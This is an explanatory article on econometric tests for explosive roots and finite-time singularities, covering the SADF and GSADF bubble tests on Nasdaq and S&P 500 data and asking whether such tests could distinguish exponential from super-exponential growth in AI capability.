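# Tests for explosive growth and finite-time singularities: what financial bubble econometrics can and cannot detect in AI progress

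## Growth curves, unit roots and what a bubble test looks for

Statistical tests for explosive growth check whether a quantity has begun to rise faster than its ordinary growth pattern can explain. Economists and physicists developed most of them to detect asset bubbles, periods in which the price of a share, a house or a commodity runs above what its expected payoffs justify. *Comparing Tests for Identification of Bubbles* (Bertelsen, 2019) compares two families of these tests whose literatures had developed almost separately. The first, from econometrics, estimates how each value of a series depends on the value before it and looks for a coefficient above 1, called an explosive root. The second fits the log-periodic power law singularity (LPPLS) model, a curve that accelerates towards a date beyond which it cannot continue.

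A similar problem arises with AI. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures capability by the time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with a given probability, usually 50%. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), an analysis of feedback loops in AI research, describes the recent growth of time horizons as "exponential (or perhaps super-exponential)". Exponential and super-exponential growth look similar over a few years of noisy data but lead to very different forecasts. Can methods built for prices tell them apart in AI progress?

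### Four shapes of growth

The growth rate of a quantity is its increase per unit of time divided by its current level. Linear growth adds the same amount in each period, so the growth rate falls as the level climbs. Exponential growth multiplies the level by the same factor in each period, which keeps both the growth rate and the doubling time constant. Growth is superexponential when the growth rate rises, which shortens doubling times. Doubly exponential and hyperbolic growth are both examples. All four curves in the table start at 1.

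| Time t | Linear: 1 + t | Exponential: 2^t | Doubly exponential: 2^(2^t − 1) | Hyperbolic: 6/(6 − t) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 8 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 4 | 8 | 128 | 2 |
| 4 | 5 | 16 | 32,768 | 3 |
| 5 | 6 | 32 | about 2.1 billion | 6 |
| 6 | 7 | 64 | about 9 billion billion | infinite |
| Growth rate at time t | 1/(1 + t), falling | 0.69, constant | 0.48 × 2^t, doubling each period | 1/(6 − t), without limit as t nears 6 |

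(These are instantaneous rates. A rate of 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2, doubles the level in one period when it compounds continuously.)

The hyperbola is the slowest curve in the table for most of its length, and it only catches up with the straight line at time 5. It then reaches 60 at time 5.9, 600 at time 5.99 and no finite value at time 6. Its growth rate depends only on the time left, 1/(t_c − t), where t_c is the critical time, here 6. The first doubling takes 3 periods, the next 1.5 and the one after that 0.75, so infinitely many doublings fit into 6 periods. Mathematicians call such a date a finite-time singularity. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* recounts a toy model of AI progress that the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff built on this pattern in 1985. If AI did the work of doubling computing speeds, and each doubling took half as long as the one before, then a first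 doubling of two years would lead to infinitely many within four years. Few if any researchers expect a real process to reach infinity. They expect it to hit some limit first and the model to fail before t_c.

Three of the four curves come from the equation dA/dt = k·A^r, in which the amount added per unit of time is proportional to a power of the level A. Growth is linear when r = 0 and exponential when r = 1, and any r above 1 produces a singularity. The hyperbola in the table has r = 2 and k = 1/6, so its proportional growth rate is always one sixth of its level.

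Superexponential growth and a singularity always occur together in this family, but other equations can produce the first without the second. If dA/dt = A·log A, growth is doubly exponential, so A eventually overtakes every exponential but stays finite at every date. A singularity requires that the time needed to grow from the present level to infinity (the integral of 1/(dA/dt) over all higher values of A) is finite. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* gives the example of a quantity that grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the month after. If the pattern continues, the curve is roughly e^(0.05t²), which has no singularity.

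The condition covers every level the quantity has yet to reach. Finite data therefore cannot establish or exclude a singularity unless the analyst first assumes a form for the curve, and any estimate of t_c depends partly on that assumption.

### What becomes of a shock

Econometric tests need no curve with a t_c in it. They start from an autoregression, an equation that predicts each value of a series from the one before:

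y_t = φ·y_(t−1) + error

Suppose each value of a series is φ times the previous value plus a random error, and a single error of 1 hits the series when it would otherwise stay at zero. After n periods, φ^n of that shock remains. With φ = 0.9, about 0.35 remains after ten periods and 0.005 after fifty, so the series returns to its old level and is called stationary. With φ = 1, the shock is permanent. Each value is the previous one plus a random step, so the series has no level to return to and is said to have a unit root. With φ = 1.02, the shock grows to 1.2 after ten periods, 2.7 after fifty and 7.2 after a hundred. The series then has an explosive root, and it moves away from its old path at a rate proportional to its distance from that path. *Explosive Behavior in the 1990s Nasdaq* (Phillips, Wu and Yu, 2007) plots series with these three coefficients and defines market exuberance as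 a stretch of data in which φ exceeds 1.

Adding a constant, which econometricians call drift, to the right-hand side makes a unit-root series rise by that amount in an average period, with random steps on top. If the drift is strong, the plot can look nearly straight. Skrobotov (2022), in *Testing for explosive bubbles*, points out that researchers have differed over how much drift to allow when no bubble is present, and that the test statistic follows a different distribution once drift outweighs the accumulated random steps. The usual tests assume that drift does not outweigh them, which is reasonable for most share prices but doubtful for a steeply trending measure of AI capability.

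### Levels or logs

In the series 1, 2, 4, 8, each value is twice the last, so φ = 2 and the series has an explosive root even though its growth rate never changes. Its base-2 logarithms are 0, 1, 2, 3. Each of these is the last one plus 1, so the logged series has a unit root with a drift of 1. Whether the same data count as explosive therefore depends on whether they are measured in levels or logarithms.

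A plain exponential already has an explosive root in levels, so a test on levels cannot show that growth is faster than exponential. Showing that requires an explosive root in the logs. For example, the series 2, 4, 16, 256 has base-2 logs of 1, 2, 4, 8, which double at each step, so its growth is doubly exponential.

A hyperbola also looks explosive in logs, but no single autoregressive root φ fits it. In an autoregression with drift and no errors, each step is φ times the step before. The natural log of the hyperbola in the table rises by 0.18, 0.22, 0.29, 0.41 and 0.69, so the ratio between neighbouring steps climbs from 1.2 to 1.7, and the root becomes more explosive as t approaches t_c. The log of the curve e^(0.05t²) rises by 0.05, 0.15, 0.25 and 0.35, so its ratio falls from 3 towards 1. A lasting explosive root in the log of a rising series therefore means superexponential growth,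 but some superexponential growth produces no lasting explosive root.

A further difficulty is deciding which measure to take the log of. Elo ratings in chess are already logs of a player's underlying strength. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* observes that chess programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo, and therefore exponentially in their odds of beating a fixed opponent. A finding of superexponential growth may depend on which scale is used, but a finding of a singularity does not, because when a quantity goes to infinity, its log does too, on the same date.

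### Why a bubble has an explosive root

Economists look for φ above 1 in prices because of an argument about what a buyer will pay. Gürkaynak (2005), in *Econometric Tests of Asset Price Bubbles*, starts from the standard condition that today's price equals the price and dividend that investors expect one period later, discounted at the return r that they could earn elsewhere:

P_t = E_t(P_(t+1) + D_(t+1)) / (1 + r)

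Here P is the price, D the dividend and E_t the expectation at date t. *Dissecting the dot-com bubble in the 1990s NASDAQ* (Fan, 2022) solves the equation forward by replacing next period's price with the discounted dividend and price of the period after, and repeating this up to some date T. Today's price then equals the sum of all expected dividends up to T, each discounted to the present, plus the discounted price at T. If the asset expires at T, as a bond does, that last price is zero. The final buyer will pay only for the remaining income, and each earlier buyer, knowing this, will do the same, so there can be no bubble. A share has no expiry date, so its discounted price need not shrink to zero as T moves further into the future. Whatever remains of that price is the bubble, B_t, and the discounted dividends are the fundamental value.

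The pricing condition does not fix the size of the bubble, only how it must grow:

E_t(B_(t+1)) = (1 + r)·B_t

If investors can earn a return r of 5% elsewhere, one who pays 20 more than a stock's dividends justify has to expect that excess to be worth 21 a year later. The excess, or bubble, therefore follows an autoregression with a root of 1 + r. *Rational Bubbles in Stock Prices?* (Diba and Grossman, 1985) shows that news of size z at date τ adds (1 + r)^(t−τ)·z to the bubble by date t. Economists call the bubble rational because every buyer expects an ordinary return. A risk of collapse makes the bubble grow faster while it lasts. If it has a 0.9 probability of surviving each year and otherwise vanishes, it has to grow by 1.05/0.9 − 1, or about 17%, in each year it survives.

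With a constant r and no collapse, the bubble grows exponentially at rate r, but the price as a whole can grow at an increasing rate. If the fundamental value stays at 100 and r is 10%, a bubble of 10 adds 1 to a price of 110, a growth rate of 0.9%. The price grows at 5% when the bubble reaches 100, and at 9.1% when the bubble reaches 1,000. The log of the price therefore bends upwards for a time, then straightens as the growth rate approaches 10%.

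Economists disagree about how far they can rely on logs. Phillips and colleagues used a log approximation of the pricing equation, acknowledged that it may suit wandering series poorly, and reported very similar results from logs and levels. *Testing for rational bubbles in a co-explosive vector autoregression* (Engsted and Nielsen, 2010) objects that the approximation needs a stable average ratio of dividends to prices, and so "rules out bubbles from the outset". *Unit root testing for bubbles* (Waters, 2008), however, reports that using logs makes it possible to detect one type of simulated bubble that earlier unit root tests had missed. The objection applies more to the derivation than to the practice, because a regression on log prices still measures whether their growth accelerates, whatever theory is used to explain the acceleration.

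A bubble implies an explosive root in prices, but prices can also have an explosive root without a bubble if one of the pricing equation's assumptions fails. The equation assumes that investors are risk-neutral and have the same information, that the discount rate is constant and, in most tests, that nobody expects the behaviour of dividends to change. For almost every paper that found a bubble, Gürkaynak could point to another that relaxed an assumption about fundamentals and fitted the data equally well. Phillips and colleagues themselves show that a discount rate that varies over time can make the fundamental value explosive.

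### False positives and power

A statistical test starts from a null hypothesis, a description of the data that the analyst keeps unless the evidence against it is strong. In a bubble test, the null is a unit root, φ = 1, and the alternative is φ above 1. The analyst estimates φ by regression, subtracts 1, and divides the result by the standard error of the estimate. This ratio is called the augmented Dickey–Fuller (ADF) statistic when the regression also includes past changes in the series to account for short-run dependence. Most analysts use the statistic to test for stationarity, φ below 1, and reject the null when the statistic is far enough into the left tail of its distribution. Bubble tests use the right tail, so they are called right-tailed unit root tests.

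To find the critical value, the analyst simulates many series in which the null is true and computes the test statistic for each. The critical value is the one that only 5% of these statistics exceed, and the analyst rejects the null if the statistic from the actual data is above it. For example, Engsted and Nielsen estimated a root of 1.0465 for the ratio of US share prices to dividends over 1872–2000. The ADF statistic was 1.04, large enough to strongly reject the unit root.

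A rejection when the null is true is a false positive. A 5% critical value produces false positives 5% of the time if the real data resemble the simulated series. When they do not, the rate can be far higher. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Technology Fundamentals and False Bubble Detection*, simulated share prices that reflected the gradual adoption of a new technology and contained no bubble. A standard test at the 5% level rejected the null in 93% to 100% of samples.

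Rerunning the test as each new figure arrives makes a false alarm more likely. Each test has a 5% chance of one, so twenty independent tests would have a 64% chance of at least one. Successive tests on a growing record share most of their data, so the risk builds up more slowly, but Bertelsen warns that with enough test dates a false alarm is almost certain. Recursive tests, which run the ADF regression over many stretches of the data, can avoid this problem by comparing the largest statistic with a critical value simulated for that maximum.

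Power is the probability that a test rejects a false null hypothesis. Short records and noise reduce it, and the shape of the bubble can too. In 1991 the economist George Evans simulated bubbles that occasionally collapse to a small value and then start growing again. According to Gürkaynak, tests on the whole record missed these bubbles more than half the time even when a large bubble had a 95% chance of surviving each period, and almost always when the chance was below 75%. The collapses make the whole series look stationary, even though it is explosive much of the time. A test's failure to reject is weak evidence against a bubble unless the test's power is known.

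When a bubble test is applied to AI, the null hypothesis is steady exponential progress, in which the log of the time horizon rises by a constant plus random steps. The alternative is an explosive root in that log. The dispute over fundamental values does not arise, because acceleration would be the finding itself and not a sign of something else. Error rates matter more here because the drift under this null is strong and the record covers only a few years, whereas Engsted and Nielsen had more than a century of prices. A false positive would mistake steady exponential growth for acceleration. If the test has low power, it could fail to reject a unit root for some time after a real acceleration had begun.

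## The Nasdaq, 1973–2005: the first recursive test for an explosive root

Phillips, Wu and Yu designed their recursive test to fix a weakness in earlier tests of US share prices. Diba and Grossman had looked for explosive behaviour in more than a century of prices and found none. Evans then showed by simulation that tests like theirs usually miss explosive behaviour even in data that contain bubbles.

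### How a collapse hides a bubble

Diba and Grossman relied on differencing, which replaces each value of a series with its change from the previous value. Differencing makes a unit-root series stationary, because only its random steps and any drift remain, but the differences of an explosive series are themselves explosive. For example, the series 1, 2, 4, 8 has differences of 1, 2, 4. In the 1988 version of their work, they used the inflation-adjusted Standard and Poor's index for 1871–1986 and found that both prices and dividends were nonstationary in levels but stationary in differences. They also found some weaker evidence that prices and dividends were cointegrated, which means that a fixed combination of the two series is stationary, so they don't drift apart permanently. They concluded that share prices contained no rational bubbles, and that any apparent gap between prices and fundamentals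 came from measuring the fundamentals badly.

*On the Inception of Rational Bubbles in Stock Prices* (Diba and Grossman, 1986) gave a theoretical reason to think a single test on the whole record was sufficient. A share price cannot fall below zero, which rules out negative bubbles. If a bubble reached zero, its expected value one period later would be (1 + r) × 0 = 0, and a quantity that averages zero and is never negative must be zero. A bubble that had burst could therefore never restart, so any bubble in the record must have been there since trading began.

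Evans's reply was that a bubble that falls only to a small positive value can grow again without breaking any rule of the theory. His model has two phases, which van Norden and Vigfusson (1996), in *Avoiding the Pitfalls*, write as follows:

B_(t+1) = (1 + r)·B_t·u_(t+1), if B_t ≤ α

B_(t+1) = [δ + ((1 + r)/π)·θ_(t+1)·(B_t − δ/(1 + r))]·u_(t+1), if B_t > α

Here u is a random multiplier that averages 1. While the bubble B is no larger than the threshold α, it grows at the ordinary return r. Above α, it survives with probability π (θ = 1) and otherwise drops to about δ (θ = 0). Dividing by π makes a surviving bubble grow faster, which keeps expected growth at r. Evans set r to 0.05, α to 1 and δ to 0.5, started the bubble at 0.5 and tried values of π from 0.999 down to 0.25.

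A cycle without noise shows how such a bubble affects a regression. With π = 0.75, the bubble takes 15 periods to grow from 0.5 to 1.04, and four more to reach 2.81. If it then collapses to 0.5, regressing each change on the level before it over all 20 periods gives an estimate of φ of about 0.52, which looks firmly stationary, although the bubble grew in 19 of the 20. The estimate is low because the one large fall started from the highest level, and least squares gives such extreme points the most influence. If the regression stops just before the collapse, the estimate is 1.43.

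Van Norden and Vigfusson reran Evans's experiment on simulated series of 100 observations and got percentages within five points of his. The table shows their results for Bhargava's statistic, which can reject a unit root in favor of either stationarity or explosive growth.

| Chance that a large bubble survives each period (π) | Test finds an explosive root | Test finds stationarity |
|---|---|---|
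| 0.999 | 95% | 0% |
| 0.99 | 58% | 1% |
| 0.95 | 15% | 18.5% |
| 0.85 | 4.5% | 90% |
| 0.75 | 2% | 94.5% |
| 0.50 | 1% | 97% |
| 0.25 | 0% | 97% |

Every one of these series contained a bubble. A second statistic of Bhargava's did worse, detecting no explosive roots when π was 0.95 or lower. The detection rate drops steeply between π = 0.99 and π = 0.95 because far more series include a collapse. A bubble that crosses the threshold after 15 periods could collapse in any of the remaining 85, and its chance of surviving them all is about 43% when π is 0.99 and about 1% when π is 0.95. In *Pitfalls in Testing For Explosive Bubbles in Asset Prices*, Evans concluded that standard tests cannot reliably detect bubbles of this kind.

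One way around the problem was to model the collapses directly, with one equation for growth, another for collapse and a rule for switching between them. Van Norden and Vigfusson tried two such tests on Evans's bubbles. When they required statistically significant coefficients, one test detected 77% of the bubbles at π = 0.75, but only 5% at π = 0.99 and 3% at π = 0.25. The other test's detection rate varied less but never exceeded about 64%. Both tests also require the analyst to specify how a bubble collapses, and the theory gives little guidance on that.

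### The SADF test, step by step

Phillips and colleagues kept the ordinary regression but ran it repeatedly, ending the sample at every possible date. A collapse can hide the growth before it, so some of the regressions should end before the collapse, and nobody knows in advance when that will be.

Each regression has the same form:

Δy_t = μ + (φ − 1)·y_(t−1) + ψ_1·Δy_(t−1) + … + ψ_k·Δy_(t−k) + ε_t

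The left side is the change in the series during month t; for the Nasdaq, y is the log of the inflation-adjusted index. The constant μ allows for drift. The ADF statistic comes from the coefficient on y_(t−1), which is zero under a unit root and positive under an explosive root. The k past changes account for short-run dependence, and ε is the error. To choose k, Phillips and colleagues started with 12 past changes and dropped the oldest, one at a time, until the oldest remaining one was significant at the 5% level.

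The first window must be long enough to give a usable estimate but short enough that the test can still detect early episodes. Phillips and colleagues used 10% of the sample. Their data covered 389 months, from February 1973 to June 2005, so the first window held 39 months and ended in April 1976. Phillips, Shi and Yu later recommended a fraction of 0.01 + 1.8/√T for a sample of T observations, as Skrobotov reports. This is also about 10% for 389 months, but it is larger for shorter samples.

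The window then grows by one month at a time, always starting in February 1973, until it ends in June 2005. This gives 351 regressions, each with its own ADF statistic. The largest of these, the supremum, is the SADF statistic.

The largest of 351 statistics will be high even if nothing unusual has happened, so Phillips and colleagues simulated a critical value for the maximum. They computed the statistic on the same growing windows in 10,000 simulated series with a unit root and kept the largest value from each series.

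A rejection shows that the series was explosive at some point, but not when. To date the episode, Phillips and colleagues compared each ADF statistic with the critical value for a single test. The episode starts in the first month in which the statistic rises above that value and ends in the first later month in which it falls below. The 5% critical value is −0.08. It is negative because least squares tends to underestimate φ, so the statistic is usually negative when the true root is 1. An estimated root slightly below 1 can therefore count as explosive.

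If its assumptions hold, the SADF test has a 5% chance of a false positive over the whole record, whereas the dating rule has roughly a 5% chance of one at each date.

One of those assumptions is that drift stays small compared with the accumulated random steps. From 1973 to 1989 the log of the real Nasdaq rose by an average of 0.00227 a month, with random steps of about 0.054. Had that pattern lasted all 389 months, drift would have added 0.88 to the log, and the random steps would typically have moved it about 1.07 up or down. The assumption therefore holds tolerably well for the early windows but poorly by the end. Skrobotov reports a recommendation to compare the statistic with critical values for both weak and strong drift.

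A change in the drift is a more serious problem. Skrobotov cites work by Sollis showing that it can make the test reject a unit root when no explosive root is present. A series that moves just once from one steady growth rate to a higher one may therefore be classified as explosive. Errors whose effects fade very slowly can also produce false positives, according to a study by Lui that Skrobotov describes.

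### What the test found in the Nasdaq

The Nasdaq Composite rose from 329.80 at the end of October 1990 to 5,048.62 on 10 March 2000, and fell to 1,335.31 by the end of 2002. An ADF test on the full 1973–2005 price record did not reject a unit root at the 5% level. The SADF test rejected it at the 1% level for the same prices, but found no evidence of an explosive root in dividends.

The ordinary ADF test fails on this record largely because the record runs past the peak. When Phillips and colleagues applied the test only to data from January 1990 to December 1999, which end just before the peak, the statistic was 2.309, above the 1% critical value of 0.60. But an analyst would have to know roughly when the boom ended to choose that window.

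In the dating exercise, the statistic stayed below its critical value in all 230 windows that ended between April 1976 and May 1995, including those that ended in the months before the crash of October 1987. It rose above the critical value in June 1995, peaked in February 2000, a month before the index did, and was back below the critical value by August 2001.

Alan Greenspan, then chairman of the US Federal Reserve, gave his speech on "irrational exuberance" on 5 December 1996. US shares fell by 2% the next day but soon resumed their rise. The estimated start of the explosive growth precedes the speech by 18 months, and Phillips and colleagues argue that this gives the remark empirical content. The finding supports Greenspan in that prices were already following an explosive path when he spoke, but an autoregression cannot show whether they were irrational.

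Phillips and colleagues also estimated how explosive the path was. Least squares gave φ = 1.025 for 1990–1999. Because least squares is biased downward here, they simulated series with many values of φ and looked for the value whose average least-squares estimate matched 1.025. This method, called indirect inference, gave 1.033, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.016 to 1.050. Extending the data to June 2000 raised the estimate to 1.040.

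With a root of 1.04 on log prices, the log of the ratio of price to fundamental value grows by 4% a month, so the ratio itself grows faster than exponentially. Phillips and colleagues supposed that the index was 10% too high in June 1995. The log of 1.10 is 0.0953, which grows to 1.0025 after 60 months at 4%, making the price 2.73 times its fundamental value. For comparison, the index's peak was 2.59 times its level at the end of 2001 and 3.78 times its level at the end of 2002.

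The match is less impressive than it looks, because the data don't determine the initial 10%. An initial overvaluation of 5% would have grown to 67% over the same period, and one of 20% to about 580%. Explosive growth magnifies small differences at the start, which also makes any forecast from an explosive root fragile.

### What the dividends can rule out

Explosive dividends could have made prices explosive without a bubble, so testing both series is necessary. In the full sample, the dividend statistic never exceeded its critical value. For 1990–1999 it was so low that the test rejected a unit root in favour of stationarity. If the discount rate was constant, the explosive part of the price must therefore have come from a bubble.

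The discount rate may not have been constant, however. If dividends grow at a steady rate g, the fundamental price is D/(r − g), which rises more and more steeply as the discount rate r falls towards g. With a dividend of 1 and g at 4%, the price is 20 when r is 9%, 50 when r is 6% and 100 when r is 5%. Phillips and colleagues built an example in which the discount rate declines towards a known date and then jumps, so the fundamental price follows an explosive path up to that date and then moves with dividends again. A test on prices and dividends would wrongly identify this path as a bubble and date its start and end.

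Fan raises a more basic objection, that dividends were a poor measure of what Nasdaq companies were worth. In Fan's sample of individual shares, 72% paid no dividend, rising to 91% among information technology companies. Investors valued these shares for profits the companies might distribute years later. An index of current dividends gives them a fundamental value of zero, which biases the comparison towards finding a bubble. Fan also cites Pástor and Veronesi's argument that great uncertainty about future profits can justify a high price, because every young company has some chance of becoming the next Microsoft.

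A rejection for prices but not for dividends therefore shows that prices accelerated and current dividends did not. A bubble, a falling discount rate, or rising expectations of future dividends could each produce this result.

### When did the boom begin?

Phillips and colleagues' dates changed slightly between versions. Their 2009 working paper kept June 1995 as the start, and the abstract of the 2011 article gives "mid-1995". According to Fan, the published study dates the start to July 1995 and the end to between September 2000 and March 2001, instead of August 2001. The start was also more stable than the end when they varied the sample. When they began the data in January 1990, the start stayed at June 1995 but the end moved ten months earlier, to October 2000.

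Other researchers disagreed by years about when the bubble began. A 2005 study by Cuñado and colleagues looked for lasting departures from fundamentals and found no bubble. In 2012, using a modified method and weekly data, they found one only after June 1998. DeLong and Magin used the returns implied by share prices to place the start between April 1997 and October 1998. In their history of financial crises, Aliber and Kindleberger propose two possible start dates, spring 1995 and summer 1998, each following an inflow of foreign capital.

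| Study | Evidence | Start | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phillips and colleagues, 2007 version | Monthly index from 1973 | June 1995 | August 2001 |
| Phillips and colleagues, 2007 version | Monthly index from 1990 | June 1995 | October 2000 |
| Phillips and colleagues, 2011 article | Monthly index from 1973 | July 1995 | September 2000 to March 2001 |
| DeLong and Magin, 2006 | Implied excess returns | April 1997 to October 1998 | not given |
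| Cuñado and colleagues, 2012 | Weekly index | after June 1998 | not given |

DeLong and Magin observed that past bubbles had rarely lasted more than a couple of years, so if the whole boom that began in 1995 was a bubble, it was an unusually long one.

Fan tried to reconcile the dates by testing individual Nasdaq shares with the GSADF test, which varies both the start and the end of the window, and by replacing dividends with another measure of fundamentals. The results suggest that the boom consisted of several overlapping episodes and that internet shares had two starting dates. An index that combines thousands of companies can merge such episodes or let opposite movements cancel out. If so, the 1995 and 1998 estimates each captured part of the same boom, and no single date fits the whole index.

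### What "real time" means

The statistic for June 1995 uses only prices up to that month, so an analyst could have computed it in July 1995. Economists describe such methods as working in real time for this reason, though no one computed the statistic then. The study's data end in June 2005, more than five years after the peak, and several choices depended on what had happened since 1995. The authors picked the Nasdaq because it had boomed and crashed, and they set the first window at 10% of a sample whose length nobody in 1995 could have known. The SADF test, which guards against false alarms over the whole record, also requires all of that data. An analyst in 1995 would have had only the month-by-month comparison with the 5% line.

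The explosive phase may have begun before the first crossing. By 1995 the regression contained 22 years of ordinary prices, so a new explosive phase had to last long enough to shift the estimate before the test could detect it.

If read as a warning of a crash, the signal would have come 57 months before the peak. DeLong and Magin calculated that an investor who bought the Nasdaq in August 1995 and held it through the crash would still have earned an average real return of 9.3% a year up to November 2005. The 2007 version dates the end of the explosive episode to 17 months after the peak, and the 2011 article dates it to six to twelve months after. These dates are late because every window still began in 1973, and a few months of falling prices take time to outweigh a decade of rising ones.

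## The S&P 500, 1871–2010: finding and dating several episodes

The SADF test suited the Nasdaq because that record contained one great boom, near its end, but a longer record usually contains several. Every SADF window starts at the first observation, so the first collapse stays in all the later regressions. In *Testing for Multiple Bubbles*, Phillips, Shi and Yu (2015) therefore let the start of the window move as well as the end, and tried the new test on 140 years of US share prices.

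### How the first bubble hides the second

Suppose a series wanders, climbs explosively, collapses, wanders again and then starts a second explosive climb. During the second climb, the SADF window still contains the first collapse, which lowers the estimated root, as the collapses did in Evans's simulations. *Testing for Multiple Bubbles 1* (Phillips, Shi and Yu, 2013), a draft of the 2015 article, derives this effect for long samples. If the true root in both bubbles is 1 + c/T^α, where T is the number of observations and c and α set the strength of the growth, the estimate during a second bubble shorter than the first tends towards 1 − c/T^α. With the values used in the draft's simulations (T = 100, c = 1, α = 0.6), the true root is 1.063 but the estimate would be about 0.937, so the regression would classify the explosive series as stationary.

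If the first bubble lasted longer than the second, SADF dating misses the second altogether, and more data will not help. It does find a second bubble that lasted longer than the first, but late by the length of the first. For example, after a 10-month bubble, it would miss the first 10 months of a 20-month one.

An analyst could also restart the SADF test after each collapse it detects, which removes the earlier bubble from the window. This sequential version works in theory, but only if the test has detected the earlier bubble.

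### Moving both ends of the window

The GSADF test, also called the PSY test after its three authors, runs the same ADF regression over every window longer than a chosen minimum. Let r_1 and r_2 be the start and end of a window as fractions of the sample, and r_0 the minimum length. The statistic is the largest one found:

GSADF(r_0) = max ADF(r_1, r_2), for r_2 from r_0 to 1 and r_1 from 0 to r_2 − r_0

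Setting r_1 to 0 throughout gives the SADF statistic. With 1,680 months of data and a minimum window of 36 months, SADF has 1,645 possible windows and GSADF has about 1.35 million.

The draft illustrates the difference with 400 simulated prices containing several of Evans's collapsing bubbles. The SADF statistic for the whole series was 0.71, below even the 10% critical value of 1.19. For the second half alone it was 1.39, above the 5% critical value of 1.30, so the result depended on where the sample began. The GSADF statistic was 8.59, far above its 1% critical value of 2.71, and came from the window covering observations 289 to 333, the largest climb in the series.

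Searching more windows also raises the critical value. For 400 observations and a minimum window of 10%, the 5% critical value is 1.50 for SADF and 2.21 for GSADF. Raising the minimum window to 40% lowers the GSADF value to 1.55, because the test then searches fewer windows and leaves out the short, noisy ones.

The minimum window is a fraction 0.01 + 1.8/√T of the sample, where T is the number of observations. That gives 90 months for a record of 1,680 months, 19 observations out of 100, and 10 out of 30. With only 30 observations, the first test therefore needs a third of the record. The method can reliably date two bubbles only if the gap between them is longer than the minimum window, so with a 90-month minimum it cannot reliably separate booms less than seven and a half years apart.

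### From a rejection to dates

To date an episode, the analyst fixes the end of the window at the month in question, tries every permitted start, and keeps the largest result. This is the backward SADF, or BSADF, statistic:

BSADF(r_2) = max ADF(r_1, r_2), for r_1 from 0 to r_2 − r_0

The BSADF statistic for month r_2 uses no data after that month. The dating rule is the same as for SADF, but with BSADF instead of the ADF statistic and a correspondingly higher critical value. The GSADF statistic is the highest BSADF value in the record.

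Noise can push the statistic above its critical value for a month or two, so Phillips and colleagues add a minimum duration in the draft. An episode must end more than δ·log(T) observations after it starts, where T is the number of observations in the sample and δ is chosen to suit the frequency of the data. For a one-year minimum in 30 years of monthly data, they suggest δ = 5, which in base-10 logs gives 5 × 2.56, or about 13 months. They concede that such a cut-off is "inevitably arbitrary".

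### What the test found in US share prices

The series is the monthly ratio of the inflation-adjusted S&P 500 index to its dividends, from January 1871 to December 2010. Dividing by dividends removes any price growth that current dividends explain. A changing discount rate can still move the ratio, so the objection to the Nasdaq result applies here too.

In the draft, which used a 36-month minimum window, the SADF statistic was 3.30 and the GSADF statistic was 4.21, above their 1% critical values of 2.17 and 3.31. Adding three past changes to the regression lowered the statistics to 2.16 and 3.88, still above their 5% critical values of 1.70 and 3.40. The published article, which supersedes the draft, gives somewhat different dates and critical values.

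Phillips and Shi later repeated the dating in *Real Time Monitoring of Asset Markets* (2018), using S&P 500 data from January 1973 to July 2018, a 47-month minimum window and stricter critical values. The table lists their dates beside the draft's for the main episodes after 1900.

| Episode | Dates from 1871–2010 data (draft) | Dates from 1973–2018 data | Direction of prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking panic of 1907 | September 1907 to February 1908 | not covered | down |
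| Crash of 1917 | August 1917 to April 1918 | not covered | down |
| Boom before the 1929 crash | November 1928 to September 1929 | not covered | up |
| Postwar boom | September 1954 to April 1956 | not covered | up |
| Crash of 1974 | July to December 1974 | before the first test date | down |
| Boom before October 1987 | March 1986 to September 1987 | May to June 1986; July to August 1987 | up |
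| Dot-com boom | July 1995 to August 2001 | January 1996 to January 2001, with gaps | up, then down |
| Financial crisis | October 2008 to April 2009 | October 2008 to February 2009 | down |

The two studies find the same episodes but give them different lengths. The draft has one 18-month episode before the 1987 crash, while the later version has two brief spells a year apart. The later version also starts the dot-com episode six months later and splits it into six parts. An analyst using the later version in real time would have seen the signal appear in January 1996, disappear, return in May, disappear again and return in November, just before Greenspan's speech.

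SADF dating found only two episodes in the 140 years, one of which was the 1990s boom. The sequential version was similarly conservative, although it does well in simulations, and so was a third method, CUSUM (cumulative sum). CUSUM measures how far a series has risen since an initial training period by adding up its changes. It divides the total by the standard deviation of those changes and gives an alarm when the result crosses a rising threshold. Because a random walk strays further as time passes, the threshold has to grow roughly with the square root of the length of the record. With a 36-month training period, the ratio would have to stand about 116 monthly standard deviations above its starting level to set off an alarm after 1,600 months, and few booms are that large.

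### Why a crash can look explosive

Four of the eight episodes in the table are falls. The draft counts one of them, the financial crisis, in favour of the new test, GSADF, because SADF dating missed it. But the GSADF signal appeared in October 2008, a month after the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed, so it detected a crash already under way rather than warning of one.

The ADF regression compares each change with the level before it in the same way whether the series is rising or falling. In the series 100, 98, 94, 86, 70, the distance below 102 doubles at every step, so the series has a root of 2, as does one that climbs away from 98 at the same pace.

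A fall does not have to accelerate to produce an explosive root. If a series stays at 100 for four periods and then drops by 5 a period to 80, the low levels are followed by falls and the high levels mostly by no change. The regression line therefore slopes upwards, and the estimated root is 1.29. The estimate is the same if the series is turned upside down, so that a steady rise follows the flat stretch. In both cases a single change of pace is misclassified as explosive growth, the error that Sollis found in the SADF test.

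Phillips and Shi show that this is a general property of the test. They model a crash as a random walk with random, mostly downward, extra steps. This process has a root of exactly 1, yet the test statistic grows without limit as the sample lengthens. They present crash detection as a second use for the method. Applied to the gap between German government bond yields and those of Greece, Ireland, Italy, Portugal and Spain, the test gave alarms in March 2008, from October 2008 to March 2009, and from May 2010 to August 2012. A bond-market crisis pushes yields up, so the rising gap reflected a crisis rather than a bubble.

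This breadth is useful to a regulator who wants to know about any unusual movement, but it is a defect for an analyst who wants to know whether growth is faster than exponential, because a rejection alone cannot separate explosive growth from a shift in drift. The analyst can at least tell a boom from a crash by looking at a chart. Phillips and Shi (2017) also proposed running the test on the series in reverse order to detect crises and estimate when the market recovered.

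### How accurate are the dates?

The GSADF test has higher power than the SADF test on simulated bubbles of Evans's type, and its advantage tends to grow with the length of the record. With settings chosen to resemble monthly US data, SADF detected bubbles in 51% of samples of 100 observations and GSADF in 56%. With 400 observations, the figures were 83% and 98%.

The draft also reports simulations of 100-observation series, each with exactly two bubbles, so the correct count in every row is 2. The average counts for each dating method exclude series in which it detected no bubbles.

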